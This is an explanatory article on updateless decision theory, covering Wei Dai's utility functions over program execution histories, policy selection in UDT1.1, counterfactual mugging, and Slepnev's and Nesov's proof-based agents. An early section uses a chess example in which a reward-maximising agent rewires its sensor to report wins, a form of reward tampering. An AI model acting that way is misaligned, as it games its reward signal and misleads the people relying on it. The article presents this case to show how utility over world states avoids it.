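# Utility functions over the outputs of mathematical computations in updateless decision theory

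## Programs, preferences and decisions made without updating

Updateless decision theory is a theory of rational choice. Wei Dai first described it on the discussion forum LessWrong in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), hoping for a theory less prone to paradox than the existing ones. An agent that follows it chooses its responses using the probabilities it held before it observed anything. Its preferences are about how certain programs run, where a program is a mathematical object that need not be running on any machine.

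Most decision theories describe an agent's preferences with a utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a number that is higher for outcomes the agent likes better. When the outcome of a choice is uncertain, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the products to get the choice's expected utility. The usual rule is to take the choice with the highest expected utility. For example, if not betting has utility 0, the agent prefers to take a bet that yields utility 10 with probability 0.3 and utility −2 otherwise, because the bet's expected utility is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6.

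A utility function has a domain, the set of things to which it assigns numbers. The word "outcome" does not specify what this set contains. Two agents can agree on every probability and still act differently because their utility functions have different domains.

### Observations, states and programs

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) illustrates this with a chess-playing agent. A sensor delivers a reward of 1 when the agent wins and −1 when it loses. Suppose the agent can either play on, with, say, a 0.6 chance of winning, or rewire the sensor to always report 1 and lose the game on time.

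If the agent's utility is the reward it observes, the expected utility of an action $a$ is $\sum_{s,r} P(s \mid a)\,P(r \mid s)\,r$, where $s$ is the state of the world and $r$ the sensor reading. The expected utility is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for playing on and 1 for rewiring the sensor, so the agent rewires it. If the agent instead has a utility function $u$ that applies to the state of the board, the expected utility is $\sum_s P(s \mid a)\,u(s)$. This is still 0.2 for playing on, but −1 for rewiring, because the agent loses the game regardless of the sensor reading.

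The best-known theoretical agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, maximizes reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend it to utility functions on whole interaction histories, which are sequences of everything the agent does and perceives. This domain is much wider, but each member is still a record of the agent's interaction with its surroundings. The designer must also decide how to handle histories that break off after finitely many steps, either by giving them a utility, as if the agent had died, or by treating the missing part as something the agent does not know.

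If utility is defined on states, somebody has to specify which states are good, and the agent has to work out which state it is in. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes an agent that infers a model of its environment and computes utility from the model. He gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges their happiness from that belief. Hibbard's model is a program, and the utility depends partly on the history of the program's internal states. This is close to a utility function on programs, but the program serves as the agent's best account of its surroundings, and the agent would have inferred a different program from different observations.

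Dai attaches utility to programs directly. A program is a finite list of instructions, and the chess game can be one:

```
def G(position):
    move = S(position)
    return result(position, move)
```

G takes an input, `position`, and its second line passes it to the decision algorithm S, the program that *is* the agent. S is a subroutine of G, meaning that G calls it while running, and it returns a move. Another subroutine, `result`, makes the move, lets a fixed opponent reply, and returns 1 if the agent's side wins and −1 if it loses. G then returns that number. In one position, for example, S can return "Qg7", which is checkmate, or "Qb2", after which the opponent mates.

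The execution history of G, also called its trace, is the full record of its steps. G receives the position and calls S, S goes through its own internal steps and returns "Qg7", `result` finds a mate and returns 1, and G returns 1. Another program could return 1 after ten thousand steps unlike G's, so it would have the same output as G but a different execution history. A program that loops forever has an execution history but no output.

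An agent with preferences about G might assign utility 1 to the histories in which G returns 1 and −1 to the rest. It then has reason to return "Qg7", because G returns 1 if S returns "Qg7". This is a mathematical fact, like 7 being prime, and involves no sensor or board. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) gives the utility function's domain for the general case. Each program on a list has a set of possible execution histories, and the utility function assigns a real number to every way of picking one history from each set.

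Moving to programs does not by itself rule out the rewired sensor. A longer version of G could store the board in one variable and the sensor reading in another, and a utility function on its execution histories could depend on either. The third domain's advantage is its generality. Dai treats the physical universe as another program that has S as a subroutine, so preferences about the world become preferences about that program's execution. He calls translating human preferences faithfully into this form a major open problem.

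### One algorithm in several places

In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe that an environment much larger than an agent may contain copies of it. Simulations of the agent raise the same issue, as do predictors who study its code to work out what it will do. If the agent is a program S that returns Y on input X, then every program that calls S with input X receives Y. Dai extends the point to programs that call a different subroutine, S′, which always gives the same answers as S, and to looser links, such as an S′ that agrees with S on only some inputs.

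*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets out a close relative of Dai's theory. It compares the agent and an accurate predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly, they will both show 7336 when asked for 6288 + 1048, even if they differ in design. Neither display causes the other, but both depend on what the sum is.

This changes which options an agent has to weigh. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two agents who reason identically sit in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. A lone defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Someone who treats the twin's act as a separate event, with some fixed probability $p$ of cooperation, values cooperating at $1,000,000p$ dollars and defecting at $1,000,000p + 1,000$. Defection wins by $1,000 whatever $p$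 is. But the situation can also be written as a program:

```
def T():
    return payoff(S("twin"), S("twin"))
```

Both calls return the same value, so neither player can defect alone. T returns 1,000,000 if both cooperate and 1,000 if both defect. On this view, the choice is the value of a function, and the agent does better by making that value "cooperate".

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) acknowledge in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that many decision theorists reject the conclusion. Neither prisoner's act causally affects the other's, and for any fixed act by the twin, a prisoner does better by defecting. Soares and Fallenstein grant that if a programmer could alter one of the two agents after the copying, the programmer should make it defect. But they argue that someone writing the algorithm that both copies will run should not write one that defects. The dispute is therefore over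 whether a decision settles a single physical act or the output of an algorithm wherever that algorithm occurs. In Dai's theory, it settles the algorithm's output. This view is harder to apply to inexact copies. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent's influence over a merely similar agent should decrease as the logical correlation weakens, but they leave open how this would work.

### Choosing with and without updating

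A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each possible world. It updates on an observation by discarding the worlds that the observation contradicts and scaling up the remaining probabilities until they sum to 1. It then picks the action with the highest expected utility under the new probabilities. An updateless agent keeps the original probabilities. In later versions of the theory, it uses them to find the best policy, a complete mapping from possible inputs to outputs, and then does whatever that policy prescribes for the input it has received. According to the LessWrong wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, the theory evaluates policies using prior beliefs, while standard theories evaluate actions using posterior beliefs.

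Most of the time the two procedures agree, and a little algebra explains why. Take two worlds with original probabilities $w_1$ and $w_2$, and suppose that the agent receives input X only in world 1. The expected utility of answering X with Y is

$$w_1 u_1(Y) + w_2 u_2(Y).$$

If nothing in world 2 depends on how the agent would answer X, then $u_2$ is the same for every Y. The second term is then constant, so ranking answers by the whole sum gives the same order as ranking them by $u_1(Y)$ alone, which is how an agent that had updated would rank them. Dai remarks that the agent therefore does not need to set the probability of such worlds to zero and rescale the others.

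The procedures give different results when something in world 2 depends on what the agent would do in world 1. In counterfactual mugging, for example, a predictor pays the agent if a coin lands one way, based on what the agent would have done had it landed the other way. Demski and Garrabrant give a milder example, in which Alice draws a card, High or Low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability $p$ that the card is High, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. Bob does best by stating his probability honestly, and he is good at working out how Alice thinks.

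Suppose Alice draws Low. If she updates on that, she shows the card, Bob says 0, and she loses nothing. But if Alice reasons this way, Bob can tell that any card she hides is High, so he says 1 and she loses a dollar. By the original probabilities, this policy costs her ½ × $0 + ½ × $1 = 50 cents on average. If she hides the card whichever one she draws, Bob stays at $p$ = ½ and she loses 25 cents either way. Every policy that lets Bob tell the cards apart costs 50 cents on average, so an updateless Alice hides her Low card and loses 25 cents, although showing it would have cost her nothing.

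A critic might naturally object that Alice is holding a Low card, and that the dollar she would have lost with a High card is no longer at stake. Soares and Fallenstein answer that an agent who selects policies can always choose the policy of conditioning on its observations, whereas an agent who conditions cannot always imitate the best policy. That is correct, but "best" means best by the original probabilities, and the critic doubts that Alice should still be using those. Demski and Garrabrant raise the more practical worry that the method makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation that might arise.

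### Logical uncertainty

So far the agent has been unsure only about which world it is in. But S also has to judge what G returns for each move, and it may have the complete text of `result` without the time to run it. S then faces logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows.

The usual example of logical uncertainty is a distant digit of π. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, uses digit number 10^100 and notes that most people will assign a probability of about 1/10 to each possible answer. Ordinary probability theory forbids this, although it seems sensible. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, show why with the claim that the 87,653rd digit is a 7. If the claim is true, "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, because any statement implies a mathematical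 truth. The laws of probability require B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B, so a perfectly coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the reasoner must give it probability 0, so a probability of 1/10 is ruled out in both cases.

The statistician Leonard Savage raised this difficulty using the example of a bet on a remote digit of π. To follow the theory fully, the bettor would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking took up the difficulty as a general problem about logical consequence. It is central to a decision theory in which agents have preferences about programs, because what a deterministic program returns is always a mathematical fact, like a digit of π.

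### Weights for programs

An agent may also be unsure which program describes its universe, so it needs to assign weights to programs. The standard proposal gives shorter programs more weight. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. The exact length depends on the programming language, but switching between two general-purpose languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, whatever the object.

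The universal prior, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff, gives a program of $n$ bits the weight $2^{-n}$.

| Length of program | Weight | As a decimal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.125 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.03125 |
| 10 bits | 1/1,024 | about 0.00098 |

Demski and Garrabrant describe the same prior as the output of a universal computer, one that can run any program, when its input is chosen by coin tosses. Three tosses have a 1/8 chance of producing a particular 3-bit program.

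The definition admits only languages in which no program is the beginning of another, so if 101 is a program, 1011 cannot be. Without this restriction, every string of bits could be a program. The eight strings of 3 bits would then have a total weight of 1, as would the thirty-two strings of 5 bits, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. With the restriction, Kraft's inequality, which Hibbard cites for AIXI's prior, guarantees that the weights sum to at most 1.

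An output's weight is the sum of the weights of the programs that produce it. If the three programs in the table all produced the same string, and no others did, the string would have complexity 3 and weight 0.125 + 0.03125 + 0.00098, or about 0.157, with most of it coming from the shortest program.

The argument for these weights is strongest for prediction. A Bayesian predictor that starts with weight $2^{-10}$ on some hypothesis can never fall more than 10 bits behind it in logarithmic score, however much data it sees. The guarantee for decisions is weaker. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior, so other agents may still do better in particular environments. The weights have a finite sum, but an expected utility computed with them may not converge if the utilities grow with program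 length faster than the weights shrink.

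## Wei Dai's utility function over the execution histories of programs

Dai's 2009 proposal turns preferences about programs into a rule for choosing. Dai later named this first version of the theory UDT1. *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes a decision algorithm S with access to its own source code and to an input X, a bit string containing all its memories and sensory data. S has to return an output string Y. Running S to see what it returns would not help, because the question is what S should return. Dai therefore asks what would follow if S returned Y on input X instead of some other string Z.

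### The consequences of an output

Programs that call S on X, such as the chess program G, would then run differently, and anyone who knows the rest of such a program can trace the differences step by step. Dai calls these differences the computational consequences of the choice.

His wider term "logical consequences" also covers programs that call a logically linked subroutine S′ instead of S. For example, S′ might always return the first bit of whatever S would return. If S returns 10 instead of 01, every program that calls S′ on the same input receives 1 instead of 0. If S returns 10 instead of 11, S′ still returns 1 and those programs run the same way.

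When the program is the physical universe, S looks for every place where the universe calls it with input X, and returns the output that makes the universe run in the way S most prefers. But a program that only applied the laws of physics to particles would have no line that calls S, so S would have to recognise that some of the moving particles form a machine that behaves as S does. Dai also allows for universes that no program can compute and treats these as mathematical objects with S embedded in them.

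### The decision rule

Nobody knows which program our universe corresponds to, so Dai gives S a list of programs to care about: P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Suppose that what S wants from one program does not depend on what happens in another. Then S needs only a weight $w_i$ for each program and a utility function $u_i$ for that program's execution histories. The total utility is

$$U(E_1, E_2, \dots) = w_1 u_1(E_1) + w_2 u_2(E_2) + \cdots$$

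where $E_i$ is an execution history of P$_i$. Dai calls the weights a probability distribution, though one can also read them as degrees of concern.

Some preferences cannot be expressed as a sum of separate utilities, one for each program. An agent might want at least one of two programs to find a proof of a theorem, and not care whether the other finds it too. Its utility is 0 if neither program finds a proof and 1 in the other three cases. No sum gives these numbers, because the second proof would add as much utility as the first. To cover every case, Dai defines utility on the whole vector $\langle E_1, E_2, \dots \rangle$.

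McAllister writes out what one has to supply, besides the list of programs, to specify a UDT1 agent:

- a set **X** of inputs that the agent might receive, and a set **Y** of outputs that it might return;
- for each program P$_i$, a set **E**$_i$ of execution histories that the program might produce, as far as the algorithm or its writers know;
- the utility function $U$ on vectors $E$ of one history from each set;
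- a mathematical intuition $M$, where $M(X, Y, E)$ is the probability that the programs run as $E$ describes if the agent were to return Y on input X.

On receiving X, the agent computes the expected utility of each possible output,

$$EU_X(Y) = \sum_{E} M(X, Y, E)\, U(E),$$

and returns the output for which the sum is highest. Dai describes this as a brute-force search for simplicity, and expects a real agent to do something cleverer.

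A deterministic program that takes no further input has exactly one execution history. The set **E**$_i$ contains more than one only because the agent cannot tell which one is correct. $M$ therefore expresses logical uncertainty about how the programs run, while the weights, which are part of $U$, determine how much each program counts.

In $M$, X specifies the input to which S responds with Y, and is not used as evidence. The rule is updateless because programs that never give S this input keep their original weight in the sum. S can still use X to learn where it is, by checking which programs call it with that input.

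Dai leaves $M$ unspecified. He assumes that expected utility is the right way to handle uncertainty about mathematics, but calls the assumption a temporary placeholder. He generally supposes that $M$ has the full source code of the programs. McAllister notes that the formalism does not need this, as long as $M$ supplies probabilities that sum to 1 for each pair of input and output.

### Counterfactual mugging

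In counterfactual mugging, a predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent now learns that the coin has landed heads and has to decide whether to pay. Dai models the problem with a program, which in slightly shortened form is

```
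def P(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "heads" and S("heads") == "pay":
        balance = balance - 100
    if coin == "tails" and Omega(S, "heads") == "pay":
        balance = balance + 10000
```

P returns nothing. The agent cares about the balance at the end of the run, which is part of the execution history. The coin can land two ways, so the list of programs has two entries, P("heads") and P("tails"), each with weight 0.5. Dai sets the utility of a balance equal to its size in dollars. There are four vectors of histories:

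| S("heads") | Omega's prediction | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pay | pay | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| pay | refuse | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| refuse | pay | 100 | 10,100 | 5,100 |
| refuse | refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The agent's utility is highest, at 5,100, if it refuses while Omega predicts payment. If Omega is a perfect predictor, this cannot happen, so $M$ should give it probability 0 whatever S returns. Paying then yields 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = 5,050, and refusing yields 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100, so S pays. An agent that had updated on heads would have discarded P("tails"), compared a balance of 0 with a balance of 100, and refused.

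P("tails") never calls S. It calls Omega, so the $10,000 is a logical consequence of S's answer, and S has to judge how accurate Omega is. Suppose S believes that Omega predicts correctly with probability $q$, whether S pays or refuses. The expected utilities are

$$\text{pay: } 5{,}050q + 50(1-q) = 50 + 5{,}000q$$

$$\text{refuse: } 100q + 5{,}100(1-q) = 5{,}100 - 5{,}000q$$

so paying is better when $q$ exceeds 0.505. At $q = 0.9$ the agent expects 4,550 from paying and 600 from refusing. If Omega only guesses, at $q = 0.5$, refusing is better by 50, which is the $100 payment multiplied by the weight of heads.

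Omega need not be equally reliable in both cases. Let $a$ be the probability that it predicts payment if S pays, and $b$ the probability that it predicts payment if S refuses. Paying gains an expected $5{,}000(a - b)$ and costs an expected 50, so it is better whenever $a$ exceeds $b$ by more than 0.01. Dai requires only that paying make the favourable prediction more likely "by a sufficiently large margin", which here means more than one percentage point. S still has to work out $a$ and $b$ from Omega's code, and Dai offers no method for this.

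### Bayesian predictions from an urn

In Dai's second example, adapted from one by Yudkowsky, the same rule reproduces ordinary Bayesian reasoning. An urn contains 5 red and 5 white balls. A program draws them one at a time without putting them back. Before each draw it calls S with the list of colours so far, and S returns a probability $p$ that the next ball is red. The program adds $\log_2 p$ to the score if the ball is red and $\log_2(1-p)$ if it is white. A certain and correct prediction therefore scores 0, and the score is lower the less probability S gave to the actual colour. The program also takes as input a number from 1 to 10!, or 3,628,800, which determines the order of the balls. The agent wants the highest average score over all these numbers.

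Take the input "red, red". The first two balls are red in 5/10 × 4/9 = 2/9 of the orders, which is 806,400 of them. The other runs never call S with this input, so S can ignore them. Of the 806,400 runs that are left, the third ball is red in 302,400 and white in 504,000. If S treats its answers to other inputs as fixed, it has to maximize

$$302{,}400 \log_2 p + 504{,}000 \log_2 (1-p).$$

The maximum is at $p$ = 302,400/806,400 = 3/8, which is the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. A Bayesian who had conditioned on two red draws would give the same answer, but S calculates it by counting runs under the original weights.

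Dai prints the result of one run with these predictions:

| Draw | Red and white balls left | Prediction for red | Ball drawn | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 5 | 0.5 | red | −1 |
| 2 | 4, 5 | 0.444 | red | −1.170 |
| 3 | 3, 5 | 0.375 | white | −0.678 |
| 4 | 3, 4 | 0.429 | white | −0.807 |
| 5 | 3, 3 | 0.5 | red | −1 |
| 6 | 2, 3 | 0.4 | red | −1.322 |
| 7 | 1, 3 | 0.25 | red | −2 |
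| 8 to 10 | no red balls | 0 | white | 0 |

The final score is −7.977. Any other order gives the same score, because there are 252 equally likely sequences of five red and five white balls, and the probabilities that S gives to the actual colours always multiply to 1/252, whose base-2 logarithm is −7.977. An agent that ignored its input and always answered 0.5 would score −10.

S can leave a program out of its calculation only if the program never calls S with X and its run is logically independent of what S returns on X. An urn run that begins with a white ball satisfies both conditions for the input "red, red". In counterfactual mugging, P("tails") satisfies the first but not the second, because Omega's prediction depends on what S would do on heads. Dai can therefore use one rule for both problems, without a separate instruction about when to update.

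Dai also mentions a cruder way to find good predictions. S can generate a random function from lists of colours to predictions, compute the average score it would get by implementing that function, and repeat this many times. This method searches over whole policies, whereas the UDT1 formula compares outputs for a single input. In the urn problem, both methods give the same predictions. The average score is a sum of separate terms, one for each input, so S can find the best answer to each input separately, and those answers together make up the best policy.

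### Two copies that must choose differently

Dai had assumed that this would always work. In his 2010 post *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*, he acknowledged the assumption and gave an apparent counterexample.

Two copies of S receive different inputs, 1 and 2, and each must return A or B. They get $10 each if their answers differ and nothing if their answers match. Both copies want to maximize the total, so the utility is 20 if the answers differ and 0 otherwise.

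Copy 1 follows UDT1 and compares A with B. Let $s$ be the probability, according to $M$, that copy 2 returns the same letter. Nothing in the problem favours either letter, so $s$ should not depend on which one copy 1 is considering. Both A and B then have an expected utility of $20(1-s)$, so they tie whatever $s$ is, and copy 2 faces the same tie. If S breaks ties alphabetically, both copies return A and get nothing. If each copy tossed a coin instead, they would return different letters only half the time. The logical link between the copies was enough in the twin prisoner's dilemma because the best result there required them to act alike.

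Dai's repaired version, UDT1.1, evaluates policies. On receiving an input, S first sets it aside and goes through every mapping $f$ from inputs to outputs that it could implement. In McAllister's notation, $M(f, E)$ is the probability that the programs run as $E$ describes if the agent implements $f$, and the expected utility of a mapping is

$$EU(f) = \sum_{E} M(f, E)\, U(E).$$

S finds the mapping $f^*$ with the highest expected utility and returns $f^*(X)$, the output that this mapping gives for its actual input. The coordination problem has four mappings:

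| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 |
| A | B | 20 |
| B | A | 20 |
| B | B | 0 |

Two mappings still tie for first place, but the tie no longer matters. The calculation doesn't use the actual input, so both copies perform the same one and break the tie in the same way. If they choose A for input 1 and B for input 2, each copy outputs the letter assigned to its own input, and they collect the $20.

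UDT1 can solve the problem without any repair if it is given the right $M$. Suppose $M$ makes copy 1 certain that copy 2 will return B, and copy 2 certain that copy 1 will return A. Copy 1 then expects 20 from A and 0 from B, and copy 2 expects the reverse, so copy 1 returns A, copy 2 returns B, and they win. The formalism allows this $M$, but whoever wrote it had already decided which copy should return which letter. With the same freedom to choose $M$, one could make UDT1 choose any output in any problem.

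The copies can predict each other correctly and still miss the best result. Suppose the total is $20 if copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B, $12 if copy 1 returns B and copy 2 returns A, and still nothing if their answers match. If copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will return A, it returns B, because $12 is better than nothing. If copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will return B, it returns A for the same reason. Both predictions are correct, and neither copy could do better by changing only its own answer, but the total is $8 less than it could have been. UDT1.1 does more than break ties, because it compares the two mappings directly and chooses the one worth $20.

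Dai had come close to this idea in the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He considered an algorithm that imagines that its creator had enough time and computing power to write a giant lookup table listing the best output for every input the algorithm might encounter. Given an input, the algorithm works out the table's entry for it and returns that entry. Such a table is a policy, and Soares and Fallenstein later described policy selection as one of two recent insights that pointed to promising research in decision theory.

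Policy selection takes a lot of computation, though. With two possible outputs, an agent that might receive 10 different inputs has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 mappings to evaluate, and one that might receive 100 has about 10³⁰. Dai's inputs include the agent's entire memory, and if their length is unlimited, there are infinitely many mappings, so the agent cannot evaluate them one by one. But McAllister points out that an agent that remembers $f^*$ never has to repeat the calculation.

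The repair also relies on the copies having the same preferences. Dai calls it straightforward when every agent already has the same source code and preferences. But suppose each copy cares only about its own money, and one of the two successful mappings pays copy 1 $5 and copy 2 $4, while the other pays copy 1 $4 and copy 2 $5. Both copies prefer either mapping to failure, but they disagree about which is better. They have no shared utility function for ranking the mappings, so UDT1.1 does not determine which one they should use.

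### Dai's two open problems

Dai named two problems that his proposal leaves unsolved, and UDT1.1 does not solve them either. One is logical uncertainty, because $M$ is only a placeholder for a method of finding probabilities.

The task is harder than estimating a distant digit of π, because S is a deterministic program. Suppose that S pays Omega. Then "S refuses" is false in the way that "1 + 1 = 3" is false, but S still had to work out what Omega would predict if it were true. The calculation for counterfactual mugging used the number $b$ for this. If S already gives "S refuses" probability 0, the usual formula for conditional probability cannot supply $b$, because it would divide by 0. Soares and Fallenstein call questions of this kind logical counterfactuals, and count them as the other of their two insights.

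Dai's second open problem is to translate an agent's preferences faithfully into preferences about programs. His examples avoid this problem because he wrote the programs himself. The counterfactual mugging program has a variable for the agent's money, and the urn program has one for the score, so the utility function can refer to those variables. A program for the physical universe might not have a variable for money or for anything else that people care about. Someone would have to specify which of its execution histories contain, for example, a happy person, and how much better one such history is than another.

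A reply to *Towards a New Decision Theory* argues that nobody could write this specification by hand, because people act on their preferences but cannot state them in full. A computer may be powerful enough to work out what would satisfy those preferences, but it does not have them to begin with.

Both problems are hardest if the agent cares about all mathematical structures, which Dai suggests as the default. $M$ would then have to cover uncertainty in every area of mathematics, and the translation would have to turn vague human preferences into definite ones about every kind of mathematical object.

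## Preference as the definition of a fixed number

In 2010 Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, and Vladimir Nesov worked out a more compact way to write preferences about programs. Dai's agent has a list of programs and a separate utility function, while Slepnev's has a single program, `world()`, which takes no arguments and returns the utility. For counterfactual mugging, `world()` would compute the balance for both results of the coin toss and return the average. If the agent cares about how some program runs, `world()` has to include that in the number it returns.

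`world()` is deterministic and takes no arguments, so the agent's utility is a constant, and the way `world()` defines that constant expresses the agent's preferences. Slepnev uses a search for proofs in place of Dai's mathematical intuition.

### Newcomb's problem as a program

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor sets out two boxes. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take only the second box, and is empty otherwise. The agent can take only the second box (action 1) or both boxes (action 2). Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, writes the problem as a short program:

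```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The first call to `agent()` is the prediction and the second is the choice. Both return the same number, so `world()` returns 1,000,000 if that number is 1 and 1,000 if it is 2.

The agent can read the source code of both programs, but it cannot decide by running `world()`, because `world()` calls `agent()`, which would run `world()` again, and so on forever. Instead, it goes through every proof up to some maximum length and collects the theorems of the form

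$$\texttt{agent()} = a \;\Rightarrow\; \texttt{world()} = u.$$

It then returns the $a$ that goes with the largest $u$. In Newcomb's problem it quickly proves that action 1 implies 1,000,000 and that action 2 implies 1,000. Both proofs only require replacing the two calls with a number, so the agent does not need to look at its own code.

One of these theorems has a false premise, since the agent returns only one number. In ordinary logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. If the agent returns 1, then "action 2 implies 1,000" is true, but so is "action 2 implies 9,000,000". Slepnev's algorithm works only if the agent never finds a proof of the second statement.

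Suppose the agent found a proof of "action 2 implies 9,000,000". Nine million would be the largest utility on its list, so it would return 2. But `world()` returns 1,000 in that case, so the proof system would have proved something false. A proof of a false statement with a small number, such as "action 2 implies 500", would have the same result. Together with "action 2 implies 1,000", that statement shows that action 2 implies a contradiction. A contradiction implies anything, so a few more lines prove "action 2 implies 9,000,000". If the proof system is reliable and the length limit leaves room for those few lines, the agent finds only the two sensible theorems and takes one box.

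An outsider can use this argument to predict what the agent will do. The agent cannot use it, because the argument assumes that the proof system is reliable, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this strength cannot prove even its own consistency.

### World programs that never call the agent

The program above contains the text `agent()` twice, and it is tempting to think of those two places as a control that the agent sets. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, argues against this. He changes the line that fills the second box so that it calls `agent2()`, a predictor that provably returns the same number as `agent()` but may have completely different code. An agent that looked only for copies of its own code would find the choice and miss the prediction. In a reply to Slepnev, Nesov replaces the other call as well:

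```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent1() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent2() == 2 else 0)
```

The agent knows its own code as `agent3()`, which appears nowhere in this program. But if it can prove that `agent1()` and `agent2()` both return the same number as `agent3()`, it can derive the same two theorems as before and still take one box.

Telling an agent how its action enters the problem can also make it do worse. Nesov's third version is a function `world3(action)`, in which the second box still depends on `agent2()` and the agent's choice is passed in as the parameter `action`. If the agent assumes it controls only the parameter, it treats the contents of the second box as fixed. Action 2 then adds $1,000 whatever the box contains, so the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Nesov calls this explicit dependence bias. His remedy is to substitute `agent()`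 for the parameter, forget where the substitution was made, and have the agent work out from scratch how the result depends on its decision.

A 2026 restatement of functional decision theory keeps a parameter, but the parameter is a whole policy program. The environment is a program `env(policy)` that returns a utility, and the agent searches all policy programs for the one with the highest return value. For Newcomb's problem, `env` calls `policy()` once to fill the second box and once to make the choice, so taking one box wins. On this account, people who recommend taking both boxes have a different environment in mind, with an extra line that overwrites the policy's choice after the predictor has acted. The rule is much simpler than a proof search, but whoever writes `env` must already know every place where the policy has an effect. Nesov has the agent find those places.

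Slepnev concedes that proof search has little advantage over trying each action in place of the calls when those calls are easy to spot. He adds that an agent that searches for proofs will also notice an `agent2()` that provably agrees with it.

Neither method can handle every possible `world()`. Someone could write one that reads the agent's source code and gives that exact code nothing, whatever the code returns. Slepnev's algorithm is meant for worlds that depend only on what the agent returns.

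The agent takes no input in any of these programs, although Dai's agent receives observations. Nesov handles observations by letting `agent()` return a program that maps observations to actions. The agent then chooses one conditional plan without first conditioning on an observation, much as UDT1.1 chooses a policy.

### Nesov's general definition

In *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control* (Nesov, 2010), the utility no longer has to be the output of a program. The agent reasons in a first-order theory (a set of axioms with the standard rules of deduction), such as Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) or ZFC (the usual axioms of set theory). Nesov adds two symbols to the theory, $A$ for the actual action and $U$ for the actual utility, and axioms that define them.

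The new axiom for $A$ is $w(A)$, where $w(x)$ is a formula translated from the agent's program. The theory proves $w(n)$ if `agent()` returns $n$, and disproves $w(n)$ for every other $n$. If the agent returns 1, then $A = 1$ is a theorem, although the agent stops searching before it reaches a proof.

The axioms for $U$ can come from `world()` in the same way, but any axioms that define the utility will do, even if they give no method for computing it. Nesov calls these axioms the agent's preference.

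| Term | Definition | In Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | the axioms that define $A$ | the code of `agent()` |
| Preference | the axioms that define $U$ | the code of `world()` |
| Possible action | a formula that the agent can recognise and carry out | 1 and 2 |
| Moral argument | a statement $A = X \Rightarrow U = Y$ that the agent can prove, where $X$ is a possible action and $Y$ a possible utility | $A = 1 \Rightarrow U = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $A = 2 \Rightarrow U = 1{,}000$ |

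The symbol $A$ is not a possible action, even though it stands for the same number as one of them. The agent can carry out "1", but it cannot act on $A$, which amounts to "do whatever you will in fact do" and doesn't specify which action to take.

Two definitions of the same number can be very different preferences. If the agent takes one box, `world()` and the single axiom $U = 1{,}000{,}000$ both define the number 1,000,000. The agent can use `world()` to prove that its two actions have different consequences, but under the axiom every action implies the same utility, so the agent has no basis for choosing between them.

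The preference defines only the actual utility, so nobody has to assign a utility to the case in which the agent takes both boxes. The agent derives the figure of 1,000 for that case in its proofs. Once the agent has its moral arguments, it no longer needs the original preference. The axioms for $A$ imply that $A = 1$, and the first moral argument then gives $U = 1{,}000{,}000$ without any reference to `world()`.

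In Dai's theory, one has to supply a utility function on execution histories at the start. Nesov's agent discovers a utility function, and this function applies to actions. He defines it as a function $F$ that meets two conditions:

- the agent can prove $F(A) = U$;
- for each possible action $X$, the agent can prove $F(X) = Z$ for some possible utility $Z$.

In Newcomb's problem, $F(1) = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $F(2) = 1{,}000$. The second condition rules out a function defined to equal $U$ for every action. That function satisfies $F(A) = U$, but the agent cannot work out its values.

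All functions that meet both conditions agree on the possible actions. Suppose $F$ and $G$ both meet them but differ at some action $X$, so that $F(X) = Z$, $G(X) = Z'$ and $Z \neq Z'$. The agent can prove $A = X \Rightarrow U = Z$ from $F(A) = U$, and $A = X \Rightarrow U = Z'$ from $G(A) = U$. Then $A = X$ implies a contradiction, so the agent can prove that it will not do $X$. If the agent cannot prove this about any possible action, $F$ and $G$ must agree on all of them.

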